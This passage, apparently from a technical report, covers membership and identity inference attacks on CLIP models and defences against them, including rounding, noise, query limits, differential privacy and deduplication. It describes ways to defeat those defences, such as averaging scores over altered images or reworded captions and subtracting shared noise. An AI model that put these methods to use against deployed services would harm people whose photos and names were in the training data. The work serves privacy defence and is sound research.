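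A related attack on audio-text models needs only similarity scores. In *Gibberish is All You Need for Membership Inference Detection*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) take a voice recording and rank the speaker's true description against gibberish. They report 89.75% accuracy when the model had trained on one recording per speaker. The same approach would be easy to try on CLIP, but gibberish would make poor distractors for photographs, because a web-trained model will probably give almost any woman's face a higher score with "Marta Wolny" than with random characters.

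### Why the signal survives at web scale

Identity inference tests for a link between a face and a name, which the model can learn from many pairs. A wedding picture, a press photograph and a passport photo can all connect the same face with the same name, so each can reinforce that link. Larger web collections also tend to contain more pictures of the same person. A particular pair, however, usually still appears only once, so its share of the training data shrinks as the collection grows.

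The model can't infer the link between a person's face and name from general knowledge, as it can the link between an apple and its caption. Appearance may narrow down the possible names, but the model can learn which one is right only from captions about that person. Training therefore keeps changing the model until it has learned the link, as with the Japan photograph.

Better generalisation makes this signal stronger, because a model that recognises faces well can connect new photographs of a person with the ones it trained on. When the target is a single image-text pair, however, better generalisation raises the scores of members and non-members alike. The attack also compares the scores of different names for the same photograph, which removes much of the variation that hides the tiny effect of training on one pair.

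A rough comparison of Hintersdorf and colleagues' two experiments supports this explanation. On the CC3M model, the attack found about two thirds of people with ten pictures among 2.8 million pairs. On the LAION-400M ViT-L/14 model, it found about three fifths of people with 25 to 50 pictures among 400 million. The attack did almost as well on the LAION model, even though each person's share of the training data was roughly a fortieth of that in CC3M. The number of pictures of a person therefore seems to matter more than their share of the training data. However, the LAION model was also larger and much better trained, which may have helped it learn faces from fewer examples.

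The evidence on model size is mixed. On LAION-400M, Hintersdorf and colleagues identified more members when the encoder was larger. Webster and Furon found no clear relationship between model size and the share of names they could recover. At their strictest precision, they recovered far more names from the small ViT-B/32 model than from ViT-H/14.

All these tests of CLIP used celebrities, for practical and ethical reasons. Celebrities often appear in professional portraits with their full names in the caption, which probably makes them easier to learn. A private person may appear only twice, in a group photograph and in a blurry picture captioned with a nickname. The 24.9% success rate for people with one picture comes from a model that made 50 passes over a small dataset, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would find such a person in a model trained on 400 million pairs.

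## Rounding the score or adding noise to it

The simplest ways to defend a CLIP model without retraining it are to round the similarity scores the service returns or to add random noise to them. Both reduce the information in each answer. But an attack that compares a score with a threshold needs very little information, so mild rounding or noise hardly affects it. Stronger noise harms ordinary image search more than it harms the attack.

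### How much a coarser answer hides

Suppose scores average 0.24 for non-members and 0.2625 for members, and are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap of 0.45 standard deviations matches Gomez's model trained on 40 million pairs, but the standard deviation itself is an assumption. With exact scores, the AUC is 0.6248.

Rounding the score to two decimals only lowers the AUC to 0.6244. It matters only when a member and a non-member get the same rounded score, which happens in about 5% of comparisons. In those cases, the exact scores are less than 0.01 apart and the member's is higher barely more than half the time, so the attacker loses almost nothing. Rounding to one decimal lowers the AUC to 0.597. A service could go further and return only whether the score is above about 0.251, the midpoint between the member and non-member averages. It would answer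 yes for 59% of members and 41% of non-members, for an AUC of 0.589.

For noise, let $\Delta$ be the gap, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, $\omega$ that of the noise, and $n$ the number of independently noisy answers the attacker averages for each pair. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,(\sigma^2+\omega^2/n)}}\right)$$

Adding noise as large as the spread of the scores, $\omega=\sigma=0.05$, also gives an AUC of 0.589 with a single answer per pair. With 100 answers per pair, the AUC returns to 0.624.

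| What the attacker gets | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.625 | 3.0% |
| Score rounded to two decimals | 0.624 | 3.0% |
| Score rounded to one decimal | 0.597 | 2.9% |
| Yes or no at the midpoint | 0.589 | 1.4% |
| One score with noise of 0.05 | 0.589 | 2.2% |
| Average of 100 scores with noise of 0.05 | 0.624 | 3.0% |

Rounding does little to weaken the attack because even a rounded score carries far more information than the attack uses. In this example, a score rounded to two decimals carries about 4.4 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Even the exact score reveals only about 0.04 bits about whether the pair is a member.

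The threshold a yes-or-no service uses also matters. If it returns yes only for scores above 0.356, it returns yes for 1% of non-members and 3.0% of members. The AUC drops to 0.51, but an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate finds as many members as with exact scores.

The threshold attack had an AUC of 0.511 with exact scores against a model trained on 400 million pairs. That is already close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so rounding or noise can do little to weaken the attack further. These defenses matter more for CLIP models fine-tuned on small collections, and against attacks that use more than one raw score.

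### Attacks that depend on smaller differences

Rounding weakens an attack more when the attacker knows what score to expect for a particular pair. In the earlier example of a likelihood ratio attack, a pair averaged 0.31 in models trained on it and 0.29 in models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both groups. If we draw one model from each group, the model trained on the pair gives it the higher score 92% of the time. With scores rounded to two decimals and ties counted as half, this falls to 90%. With one decimal, nearly every model returns 0.3, so the attacker can do little better than guess.

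This protection depends, however, on where the averages fall. If they were 0.26 and 0.24, they would lie on either side of 0.25, where one-decimal rounding switches from 0.2 to 0.3, and the rounded scores would still favour the right model 84% of the time. An attacker may be able to move a pair close to such a boundary by cropping or fading the picture, as long as the altered picture still benefits from the model's training on the original.

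Rounding also makes it more expensive to recover embeddings or estimate gradients from scores, even where it leaves the threshold attack alone.

### Recovering the lost digits

A service that rounds returns the same score whenever an attacker resubmits the same image and caption, so repeating the query doesn't help. Averaging the scores of slightly altered copies of the image can recover the lost precision. Suppose the exact score is 0.2537, the service rounds to two decimals, and the alterations shift the score by random amounts spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005. The service then returns 0.26 for 37% of the copies and 0.25 for the other 63%, which averages to 0.2537.

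With 100 copies, the average is typically off by about 0.0005, so the attacker gains roughly one decimal place. Engineers call this dithering and use it to measure a signal more finely than their instrument's steps. Real alterations won't shift the score so evenly, and they may lower it overall. The attacker then learns the copies' average score rather than the original's, but this is often good enough because the attacker can treat every tested pair the same way.

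Yes-or-no answers also give the score away. If the service's threshold is $c$, and random alterations make the score vary around its original value $s$ with a standard deviation of $w$, the share of copies that get a yes is

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{s-c}{w}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=c+w\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

With a threshold of 0.25 and $w=0.02$, a share of 84% means a score of about 0.27. A hundred copies determine the score to within about 0.003, much less than the natural spread of 0.05. The attacker doesn't know $w$ but could estimate it with a public CLIP model. If the score is far from the threshold, all the copies get the same answer, so the attacker needs stronger alterations.

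Makers of face-recognition systems tried rounding to stop hill climbing, the method mentioned earlier of making random changes to a picture and keeping those that raise the score. In 2001 the BioAPI consortium, an industry group, recommended that such systems return only quantised scores, which are rounded to coarse steps. Most small changes would then leave the score the same, so the attacker would not know which ones to keep. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, modified hill climbing to work with such scores. Attackers have since recovered biometric templates from a single bit per attempt, as the earlier example of accept-or-reject answers showed.

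These attacks reconstruct a face rather than test membership, but they show that an attacker can combine coarse answers into a precise one. No published experiment seems to have tested rounding directly against membership inference on CLIP.

### Why fixed noise doesn't stop averaging

If every answer gets fresh noise, an attacker can easily remove it by sending the same query 100 times and averaging the answers. The operator can prevent this by giving the same input the same noise every time. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) call this "one-time randomness" in *MemGuard*, their defence for classifiers. MemGuard rounds the numbers in the input, computes a hash (a fixed scrambled code) from the result, and uses the hash to start the random number generator. Because of the rounding, an attacker can't rely on a tiny change to the input to get new noise.

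But many edits change a picture's hash without changing its content. The attacker can crop a few pixels from the edge, mirror the picture or adjust its brightness, and can also reword the caption from "a red apple" to "a photo of a red apple". If the service draws separate noise for every combination of image and caption, ten versions of each give 100 independent samples. Noise added to the embeddings is harder to average out, since ten versions of the picture give only ten samples of the picture's noise, however many captions the attacker uses.

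Diffix, a commercial system that answers statistical questions about confidential databases, had the same problem. *Diffix-Birch (2018)* describes its "sticky" noise, part of which depends only on the conditions in a question, so repeating the question produces no new sample. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, got around this by rephrasing questions without changing their meaning, which produced new noise. They also subtracted answers that shared some of their noise, which cancelled the shared part.

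Together, these two methods make it hard for the operator of a CLIP service to choose how to add noise. If the service recognises that a photograph and its cropped copy are nearly the same picture and adds the same noise to both scores, the attacker can no longer average out the noise over crops. But the noise now cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from the other, which gives the exact drop in score that Ko and colleagues' augmentation-enhanced attack relies on. Similarly, if the service adds the same noise to the scores of all captions for one photograph, the noise cancels when the attacker compares those scores.

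### Identity inference already averages

Identity inference usually combines scores for many photographs and caption templates, so noise in any single score matters less. Suppose a person's true name scores 0.27 on average with their photographs, each of 999 distractor names scores 0.20, and the service adds independent noise of 0.05 to every score. For one photograph, the true name scores highest only about 4% of the time, because the noise usually raises at least one of the 999 wrong names above it. But the wrong name that scores highest tends to change each time. Over 30 photographs and 21 templates, the true name should score highest for about 25 of the 630 photograph-template pairs, while each wrong name does so for 0.6 on average.

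The attacker would have to add the wins over all templates, whereas Hintersdorf and colleagues counted the templates separately. In practice, some distractor names fit the person's face much better than others, and noise makes these names harder to tell from the true one. Still, the attacker can collect more photographs or average the scores for each name instead of counting wins.

Rounding to two decimals would produce many ties among 1,000 names, but different photographs and templates shift the scores by more than 0.01, so averaging over them recovers the lost digits without deliberately altering the inputs. Returning only the best-matching name wouldn't help either, since Hintersdorf and colleagues' attack uses only that name.

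### What happened when classifiers hid their scores

Researchers have tested these defences much more thoroughly on ordinary classifiers. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, trained 100-class classifiers on shopping records and on hospital stays in Texas. They then restricted the output in several ways and measured their attack's accuracy, against a baseline of 50% for random guessing.

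| What the classifier returns | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| All probabilities, three decimals | 92% | 83% |
| All probabilities, one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Top class with its probability | 89% | 82% |
| Top class only | 66% | 73% |

Rounding to one decimal reduced the attack's success by two or three percentage points. Jia and colleagues found a smaller effect. On three datasets, they trained an attack on probabilities rounded to one decimal, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the same attack with full precision.

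*Use the Spear as a Shield (2020)* reports a larger effect. Rounding to three decimals changed nothing, but rounding to two lowered the attack's accuracy from 63.7% to 58.3% on the image collection CIFAR-100 and from 76.0% to 60.0% on shopping records. The attack still did better than guessing. It may have been less well adapted to rounded scores than Jia and colleagues' attack.

These classifiers were badly overfitted and often gave training examples probabilities close to 1. Rounding barely changes a difference as large as that between 0.99 and 0.6. CLIP scores are much closer together, so rounding to one decimal should remove more of the signal, as in the worked example.

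In MemGuard, a more sophisticated defence than rounding, the operator trains a classifier to detect members from the model's probabilities. For each answer, the program looks for a small change to the probabilities that brings this detector's estimate of membership to about 50%, without changing which class comes first. It applies the change with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a budget. With enough distortion, every attack Jia and colleagues tried did no better than guessing, including two they had adapted to the defence.

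*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that this success was misleading. Its attack doesn't use the probabilities. It adds random noise to an example many times and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. Training tends to move examples away from the boundaries between classes, so members should keep their class more often. MemGuard never changes the top class, so it can't affect this attack. The table compares the attack with one that uses probabilities and with a trivial rule that calls every misclassified example a non-member.

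| Dataset | Trivial rule | Probabilities, no defence | Probabilities, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

Under MemGuard, the attack on probabilities did worse than a rule that needs only the predicted class, so the model's output still contained membership information that the attack failed to use. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest treating such a result as a general warning sign. They call such defences "confidence masking" and expect rounding to fail for the same reason.

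Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed attacks of this type and found that the attacks could bypass most of the defences they tested. They also confirmed that members tend to lie farther from the decision boundary than non-members.

Both of these papers study classifiers, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained theirs on at most 30,000 examples, so the success rates are weak evidence about a CLIP model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. The argument against hiding scores applies better to CLIP, because any answer that remains useful to customers depends on the exact score, and an attacker can alter inputs to measure how far that score is from the point where the answer changes.

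### Ko and colleagues' noise test

For CLIP itself, the main evidence comes from Ko and colleagues, who added noise to the output of pretrained models and repeated their three attacks. They also measured how well each model classified the pictures in ImageNet without extra training. The results for ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M, were:

| Noise level | AUC, cosine similarity | AUC, augmentation-enhanced | AUC, weakly supervised | Zero-shot accuracy |
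|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.925 | 60.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.917 | 60.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.504 | 0.480 | 40.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.497 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 12.0% |

Noise of 0.01 hurt the augmentation-enhanced attack most. With six altered copies, that attack counts the original score and its noise seven times. Noise of 0.5 reduced all three attacks to chance, but accuracy also fell by a third. Ko and colleagues conclude that noise of at least 0.5 is needed to stop the weakly supervised attack.

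The experiment doesn't support that figure, because they tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.5. They also added the noise to the embeddings, not to the scores. If $u$ and $t$ are the embeddings of the image and the caption, and $a$ and $b$ are their noise, the noisy score is

$$(u+a)\cdot(t+b)=u\cdot t+a\cdot t+u\cdot b+a\cdot b$$

Let $\eta$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each of the embedding's $d$ numbers. The last three terms together add noise with variance $2\eta^2+d\,\eta^4$ to the score. For $d=512$ and $\eta=0.01$, this added noise has a standard deviation of 0.014. If we assume the scores have a spread of 0.05, the AUC formula predicts that the cosine similarity attack's AUC drops from 0.743 to 0.735, which exactly matches the measured drop.

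The same calculation can estimate the effect of the missing noise levels. Noise of 0.05 on the embeddings should reduce the cosine similarity attack to 0.62, noise of 0.1 to 0.55 and noise of 0.2 to 0.51. At 0.5, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 5.7, more than 100 times the spread of the scores, so 0.5 was far more than was needed to stop this attack. The calculation doesn't cover the weakly supervised attack, which uses whole embeddings.

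The accuracy figures are harder to explain. Noise of 0.5 in each of the embedding's 512 numbers has a total length of about 11, while the embedding itself has length one. With that much noise, a model could hardly pick the right one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes 40% of the time. The accuracy test may have added the noise before scaling the vectors to length one. Unscaled vectors can be much longer, so the same noise would matter less.

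The validation loss that Ko and colleagues report fits this explanation. In a batch of several hundred pairs, the highest-scoring wrong caption should beat the true one by about three standard deviations of the noise. At a temperature of 0.01, that makes a loss of about 3 × 5.7 / 0.01, or 1,710, if the noise is added to vectors of length one. The reported loss was 1,706. ResNet-101 also lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy at a noise level of 0.5, which reduced every attack to chance. If the two tests did apply the noise differently, the accuracy figures understate how much accuracy a model would lose by using that much noise to stop the attacks.

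The members and non-members in this test also came from different datasets, so the noise may mainly have hidden which dataset a pair came from. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on matched data with a small CLIP model, where there would be real memorisation for the noise to hide.

### What a formal guarantee would take

An operator may want a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard form is differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one pair. A service satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $R$ of possible answers,

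$$\Pr[\text{answers in }R\mid D]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answers in }R\mid D']+\delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the answers are nearly as likely without the pair in the training set as with it. If a pair has a 50% chance of being in the training set, then with $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, no attack can have more than about a 73% chance of guessing correctly whether it was included.

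To get this guarantee from noise alone, the operator needs the sensitivity $S$, the most that adding or removing any one training pair could change the score. For a single answer, noise from a bell curve is sufficient if its standard deviation is at least

$$\omega=\frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is about 4.8 times $S$. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so $S$ is at most 2. Using that bound gives a standard deviation of 9.7, which would make the score useless to customers. Nobody has proved a much smaller bound on $S$ for a network as complicated as CLIP.

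The operator could instead measure the average effect of training on a pair's score, but the effect on some pairs can be much larger. In the model trained on 400 million pairs, the average gap is about 0.002 if the scores have a spread of 0.05, and the formula would then give noise of just under 0.01. A photograph with an irrelevant caption might gain 0.10 from training, about ten times the noise. An attacker who knew what score to expect would see that gain immediately, so the noise would give almost no protection to the pairs that most need it.

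Cheng and colleagues tested noise on embeddings against UMID, their text-only auditing method, and describe the noise as calibrated for differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. For people with one training picture each, UMID's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.4%, still well above the 73% limit implied by that guarantee. Unless the members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to training, the noise can't have provided the stated guarantee against the whole attack. They apply the noise to each query separately, and UMID takes 100,000 gradient steps per name.

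A privacy guarantee weakens with every answer. To keep the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ over $n$ answers, the noise has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. An identity test with 630,000 scores therefore needs 794 times as much noise as one score. A service that allows unlimited queries at a fixed noise level has no overall guarantee, even if each answer has one.

Private prediction builds the bound into the service. The operator splits the training data into, say, 100 separate parts and trains one model on each, so a pair can influence only one model. For every query, the service averages the models' scores and adds noise. If it also clips each score to between 0 and 0.5 before averaging, one pair can change the average by at most 0.005. Noise of 0.024 is then enough for a single answer with $\varepsilon=1$. For 100 answers, the noise has to be 0.24, which is several times the spread of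 ordinary CLIP scores.

The models would also be weaker, because each one learns from only 1% of the data, and every query would take 100 times as much computing. To protect a person instead of a pair, the operator would have to put all of that person's pictures into the same part, which requires knowing who is in each picture. The guarantee also covers only the answers, so anyone who obtains the 100 models can attack them directly. Differentially private training avoids this problem by protecting the weights.

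### Limiting the number of queries

Query limits slow down averaging and are necessary for private prediction, since the operator has to know how many answers the noise must cover. On their own, they protect against some attacks better than others. The cosine similarity attack needs one score per pair and the augmentation-enhanced attack about seven, so no practical limit would stop either. At 10,000 scores a day, the full identity test would take 63 days, but a smaller test with ten photographs, one template and 1,000 names would take one day.

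Choquette-Choo and colleagues consider query limits unsuitable as a defence because a determined attacker can open several accounts. At the prices they found, 2,500 queries to a commercial image classifier cost about $0.25. Even with fewer than 100 queries per example, their attacks were four percentage points more accurate than the trivial rule. For just over half the people in the data, Gadotti and colleagues inferred a private attribute from Diffix with 91.7% accuracy, using at most 32 queries per person.

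Strict query limits also affect honest customers, because sorting a picture into 1,000 classes takes 1,000 scores, as many as testing one photograph against 1,000 names. The operator could instead filter queries by content, for example by refusing long lists of personal names. An attacker may still disguise such a list by spreading it over several accounts or mixing it with ordinary captions. Gadotti and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect safeguards with records that an auditor can check.

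### The cost for search and classification

Noise harms image search much more than it harms the threshold attack. Suppose a user searches a million pictures, the right one scores 0.32, and the others average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.03. With exact scores, the right picture almost always comes first. Noise of 0.01 changes little, but with noise of 0.05, about 1,800 wrong pictures typically score higher than the right one. The same noise lowers the threshold attack's AUC only from 0.625 to 0.589, and the attacker can undo that drop by averaging scores from repeated queries.

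Rounding disrupts search results less than adding noise does. The right picture still comes first when scores are rounded to two decimals, but with one decimal it ties with about 430 others at 0.3. The operator can avoid these ties by ranking the results by exact score and showing users only the rounded scores, but the order then reveals some of the information that rounding hides. An attacker who can add pictures to the collection could narrow down the target's exact score by adding some with slightly different scores and seeing which appear above and below it.

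The threshold attack's AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A change that hides the scores but preserves the order of all the scores therefore leaves the AUC unchanged and can't defend against the attack.

The operator could preserve only the rankings that customers use. In a search, the user compares many pictures with one text, so the service can add the same secret random number to every score for that text without changing the ranking. This would disrupt the threshold attack, which compares scores for different captions, but also zero-shot classification, which compares several texts with one picture. For classification, the operator could attach the secret number to the picture instead, but that would disrupt search. An attacker can remove the secret number in both cases. If it is attached to the caption, for example, the attacker subtracts the caption's average score with other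 pictures, as in the earlier correction for captions that fit almost any image.

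## Protection during training

Rounding scores or adding noise to them does not remove what the model has memorised, so an attacker can get around these defences by averaging enough scores or obtaining the weights. A developer can instead limit what the model learns from any one image-text pair or person during training. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Other measures reduce accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improve it, but they offer no such guarantee, and researchers have tested few of them against attacks.

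### A limit on every attack

The earlier definition of differential privacy covered a service's answers. For training, the "answer" is the finished model. Let $D$ be a training set without the pair $z$, and let $M(D)$ be the model that training produces, which depends partly on chance. For any attack on $z$, let $R$ be the set of models for which the attack answers "member". The true-positive rate is then the probability that $M(D\cup\{z\})$ falls in $R$, and the false-positive rate is the probability that $M(D)$ does. If training satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, the first probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the second, plus $\delta$:

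$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than 2.7% of members, or 27 of the 1,000 in the earlier photographer example. The limit is the same whether the attacker requests one score or a million, or reads the weights, because all of these are calculations on the finished model.

The limit weakens quickly as the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon=3$ it is 20%, and above $\varepsilon=4.6$ the formula gives more than 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a slightly tighter limit, but at $\varepsilon=8$ this is still 99.97%. Many published models have budgets of 8 or 10. In experiments, attacks on these models usually do far worse than the limit allows, but a better attack could change that.

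The guarantee also applies to individual pairs, so it is weaker for a person who appears in several. Removing $k$ pairs one at a time applies the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ $k$ times. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a 1% false-positive rate, the limit on the true-positive rate rises to 20% for three pairs. For five pairs it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attack. A model can therefore satisfy the definition and still connect a celebrity's name with their face. To protect people, the developer would have to treat all of a person's pairs as one record.

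### Why the contrastive loss gets in the way

The standard method of private training is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. At each update, it computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ by shortening it to $C$. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$. Removing one example changes the sum by at most $C$, so the noise can hide the change.

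This requires each example to affect only its own gradient. In contrastive training, every caption is also a wrong answer for the other images in the batch, so each pair affects the other pairs' gradients. In the invented batch of three pairs, leaving out the bicycle pair would lower the dog photo's image-to-text loss from 0.17 to 0.05 and change the gradient of that loss.

Adding one pair to a batch of $B$ can change each of the $B$ clipped gradients by up to $2C$ and adds a new gradient of length up to $C$, so the sum can change by up to $(2B+1)C$. For the original CLIP's batch size of 32,768, this is 65,537 times the maximum change for an ordinary loss. The noise would have to grow by the same factor and would obscure the gradients.

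### Private training so far

In 2023, Ko and colleagues tried to train CLIP privately with Opacus, a library for DP-SGD. They first had to replace batch normalisation, which mixes information between examples. This change alone made it hard for training to converge, and they also had limited computing resources, so they left the problem open.

In the same year, Huang, Liu and colleagues avoided the factor of $2B+1$ by clipping the gradient of the whole batch at once (*Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*, 2023). They started from OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on small image collections, with captions made from the class names. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, this training raised accuracy from 24.9% to 90.3% with $\varepsilon=1$, compared with 93.8% without differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after training was 94.7% with $\varepsilon=1$ and 95.1% without differential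 privacy.

These tasks are unusually easy to learn privately. Each collection has only ten classes, so thousands of pictures share the same few captions and the model needs to learn very little from any one picture. The guarantee covers only the new pictures, not the pairs OpenAI used. Two clipped batch gradients can differ by $2C$, but the algorithm scales its noise to $C$. If the privacy calculation also assumed $C$, the true values of $\varepsilon$ are higher than those stated.

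Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) dropped the contrastive loss in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*. Their model, DP-Cap, learns to write each image's caption word by word. The captioning loss has a separate term for each image-caption pair, so DP-SGD works without changes. They first trained DP-Cap on synthetic images, which use no privacy budget, and then on 233 million pairs from LAION-2B in batches of 1.3 million. Large batches help because the noise stays the same while the sum of the gradients grows.

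With $\varepsilon=8$, a classifier trained on the features of DP-Cap's standard-sized version reached 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the same captioner trained without privacy. Zero-shot classification lost a much larger share of its accuracy. DP-Cap classified 7.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 25.2% for the non-private captioner and 62.2% for CLIP. Its zero-shot accuracy fell to 3.2% with $\varepsilon=2$ and 1.1% with $\varepsilon=1$, while guessing would get 0.1%. With a tenth of the data and $\varepsilon=8$, accuracy was 0.7%. The captioner gives the probability of a text instead of a similarity score, so an operator could not directly substitute it for CLIP.

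Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, kept the contrastive loss but applied it within small groups. Their method, DP-GCL, randomly divides a batch of about 8,192 pairs into 512 groups of about 16, compares each image only with the captions in its own group, and clips each group's gradient separately. Adding a pair affects one group and changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most $2C$, while that sum can reach a length of $512C$. With whole-batch clipping, the sum has a length of at most $C$, however large the batch.

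The drawback is that each image has only about 15 wrong captions to learn from. Larger groups gave better results without noise, but groups of 4 to 16 worked best when noise was added.

They fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP on four collections and measured how often an image's correct caption was among its ten highest-scoring captions. They also ran a loss-based membership attack with full access to the weights. The last two columns give the share of members the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate.

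| Collection | Accuracy before fine-tuning | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=10$ | No privacy | Members found, $\varepsilon=10$ | Members found, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDES (pedestrians) | 15.5% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 87.9% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| RSTPReid (pedestrians) | 15.3% | 25.9% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 3.5% | 11.9% | 26.3% | 51.9% | 1.4% | 40.8% |
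| ROCO (medical scans) | 20.5% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

The last column confirms that fine-tuning on a small collection is far riskier than training on the web. The attack found more than half of the members among the medical scans, the case closest to the earlier hospital example. It did worst on PEDES, which has by far the most pairs.

Private training removed most of this signal, but the formal limit on attack success at $\varepsilon=10$ is above 99.99%. The evidence of protection therefore comes from testing one attack. That attack found no members on two collections, where random guessing would find 1%, so it may have been poorly suited to the private models. A hospital that wanted the stronger guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ would gain less than three percentage points of accuracy from fine-tuning on its scans.

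DP-GCL is still a large improvement on earlier methods. With $\varepsilon=10$, whole-batch clipping reached 18.5% on PEDES. Logit-DP, a 2025 method that clips the gradients of individual similarity scores, reached 16.4% and took 72 hours to train instead of three. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to train a model from scratch on web-scale data, so nobody yet knows how accurate a fully private CLIP would be.

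### Weight penalties and altered images

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This favours smaller weights, which should make it harder for the model to fit individual examples. Data augmentation alters the training images, for example by rotating, shifting or mirroring them, so that the model rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Ko and colleagues tested both on a ViT-B/32 model trained on CC12M.

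| Training | AUC, cosine similarity | AUC, augmentation-enhanced | AUC, weakly supervised | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.695 | 0.705 | 0.775 | 21.7% |
| L2 regularisation | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.746 | 16.9% |
| Data augmentation | 0.659 | 0.669 | 0.753 | 22.9% |

Augmentation is the better choice because it weakened all three attacks and raised accuracy. The model failed to converge with a stronger L2 penalty.

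However, the privacy gains are small and may not be real. Elsewhere in the paper, the weakly supervised attack has an AUC of 0.793 on the same architecture and training data, so the paper's results for standard training already differ by 0.018. The members and non-members also came from different datasets, so a lower AUC could mean only that the altered model is worse at telling the datasets apart.

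At best, these measures protect image-text pairs. Nobody seems to have tested them against identity inference. Augmentation could even make that attack stronger, because a model that handles altered pictures better may also recognise a face better in new photographs.

### Varying the captions

Vague and mistaken captions lead to the strongest memorisation, so Wang and colleagues tried to make the model less dependent on any one caption. In one experiment, they trained CLIP on MSCOCO with five captions per image, using each caption for 20 of the 100 training passes. In another, they added random noise to the text embeddings during training. They measured memorisation with CLIPMem, which compares models trained with and without a pair, and measured accuracy with a classifier trained on the image embeddings.

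| Training | Average CLIPMem | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One caption | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five human captions | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Five captions by GPT-3.5 | 0.411 | 64.5% |
| Text noise of 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Text noise of 1.0 | 0.504 | 51.9% |

Moderate noise and extra captions both reduced memorisation slightly and improved accuracy, whereas strong noise made both worse. Extra captions written by a language model worked about as well as human ones, which matters because most web images have only one caption.

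The privacy benefit is modest. With five human captions, the average CLIPMem of the ten most memorised pairs fell only from 0.792 to 0.790, so the pairs at greatest risk gained almost no protection. Wang and colleagues did not run a membership attack on these models. The method is meant to protect pairs. It could also protect people if the new captions left out their names, but the experiment did not test this.

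They also removed the most memorised pairs and retrained the model. On MSCOCO, accuracy rose sharply with the first 100 removals. Somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, it fell below the accuracy of a model retrained after removing the same number of random pairs. They argue that the first pairs removed are mostly miscaptioned, while later ones are unusual but correct examples from which the model learns something useful. A test on an image classifier supports this. After they mislabelled 200 pictures, accuracy peaked at about 200 removals.

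Removing a pair from the training data fully protects it if no copy remains, and protects a person if all of that person's pairs are removed. But the developer has to train at least one extra model to find which pairs to remove, which would be expensive at web scale. The model trained on the remaining pairs may also memorise some of them more strongly.

### Removing duplicates

By the earlier rough estimate, the cosine similarity attack would have an AUC of 0.61 for pairs that appear ten times in a training set of 400 million. Keeping only one copy of each pair would lower the AUC to 0.511. The developer also has to look for near-copies, since websites resize and crop pictures.

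Differential privacy also depends on removing duplicates, because its guarantee applies to each copy separately. If a picture and its caption occur ten times and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the guarantee for all ten copies together has an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which is almost worthless. Sander and colleagues removed near-duplicates before training DP-Cap, but did not train a second model with the duplicates left in, so their results don't show how much the removal helped.

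Removing duplicates does little to protect an image-caption pair that occurs only once, even if its caption is unusual enough for the model to memorise the pair. It also does little to protect a person who appears in several photographs, because different photographs of the same person aren't duplicates.

### Detaching a name from a face

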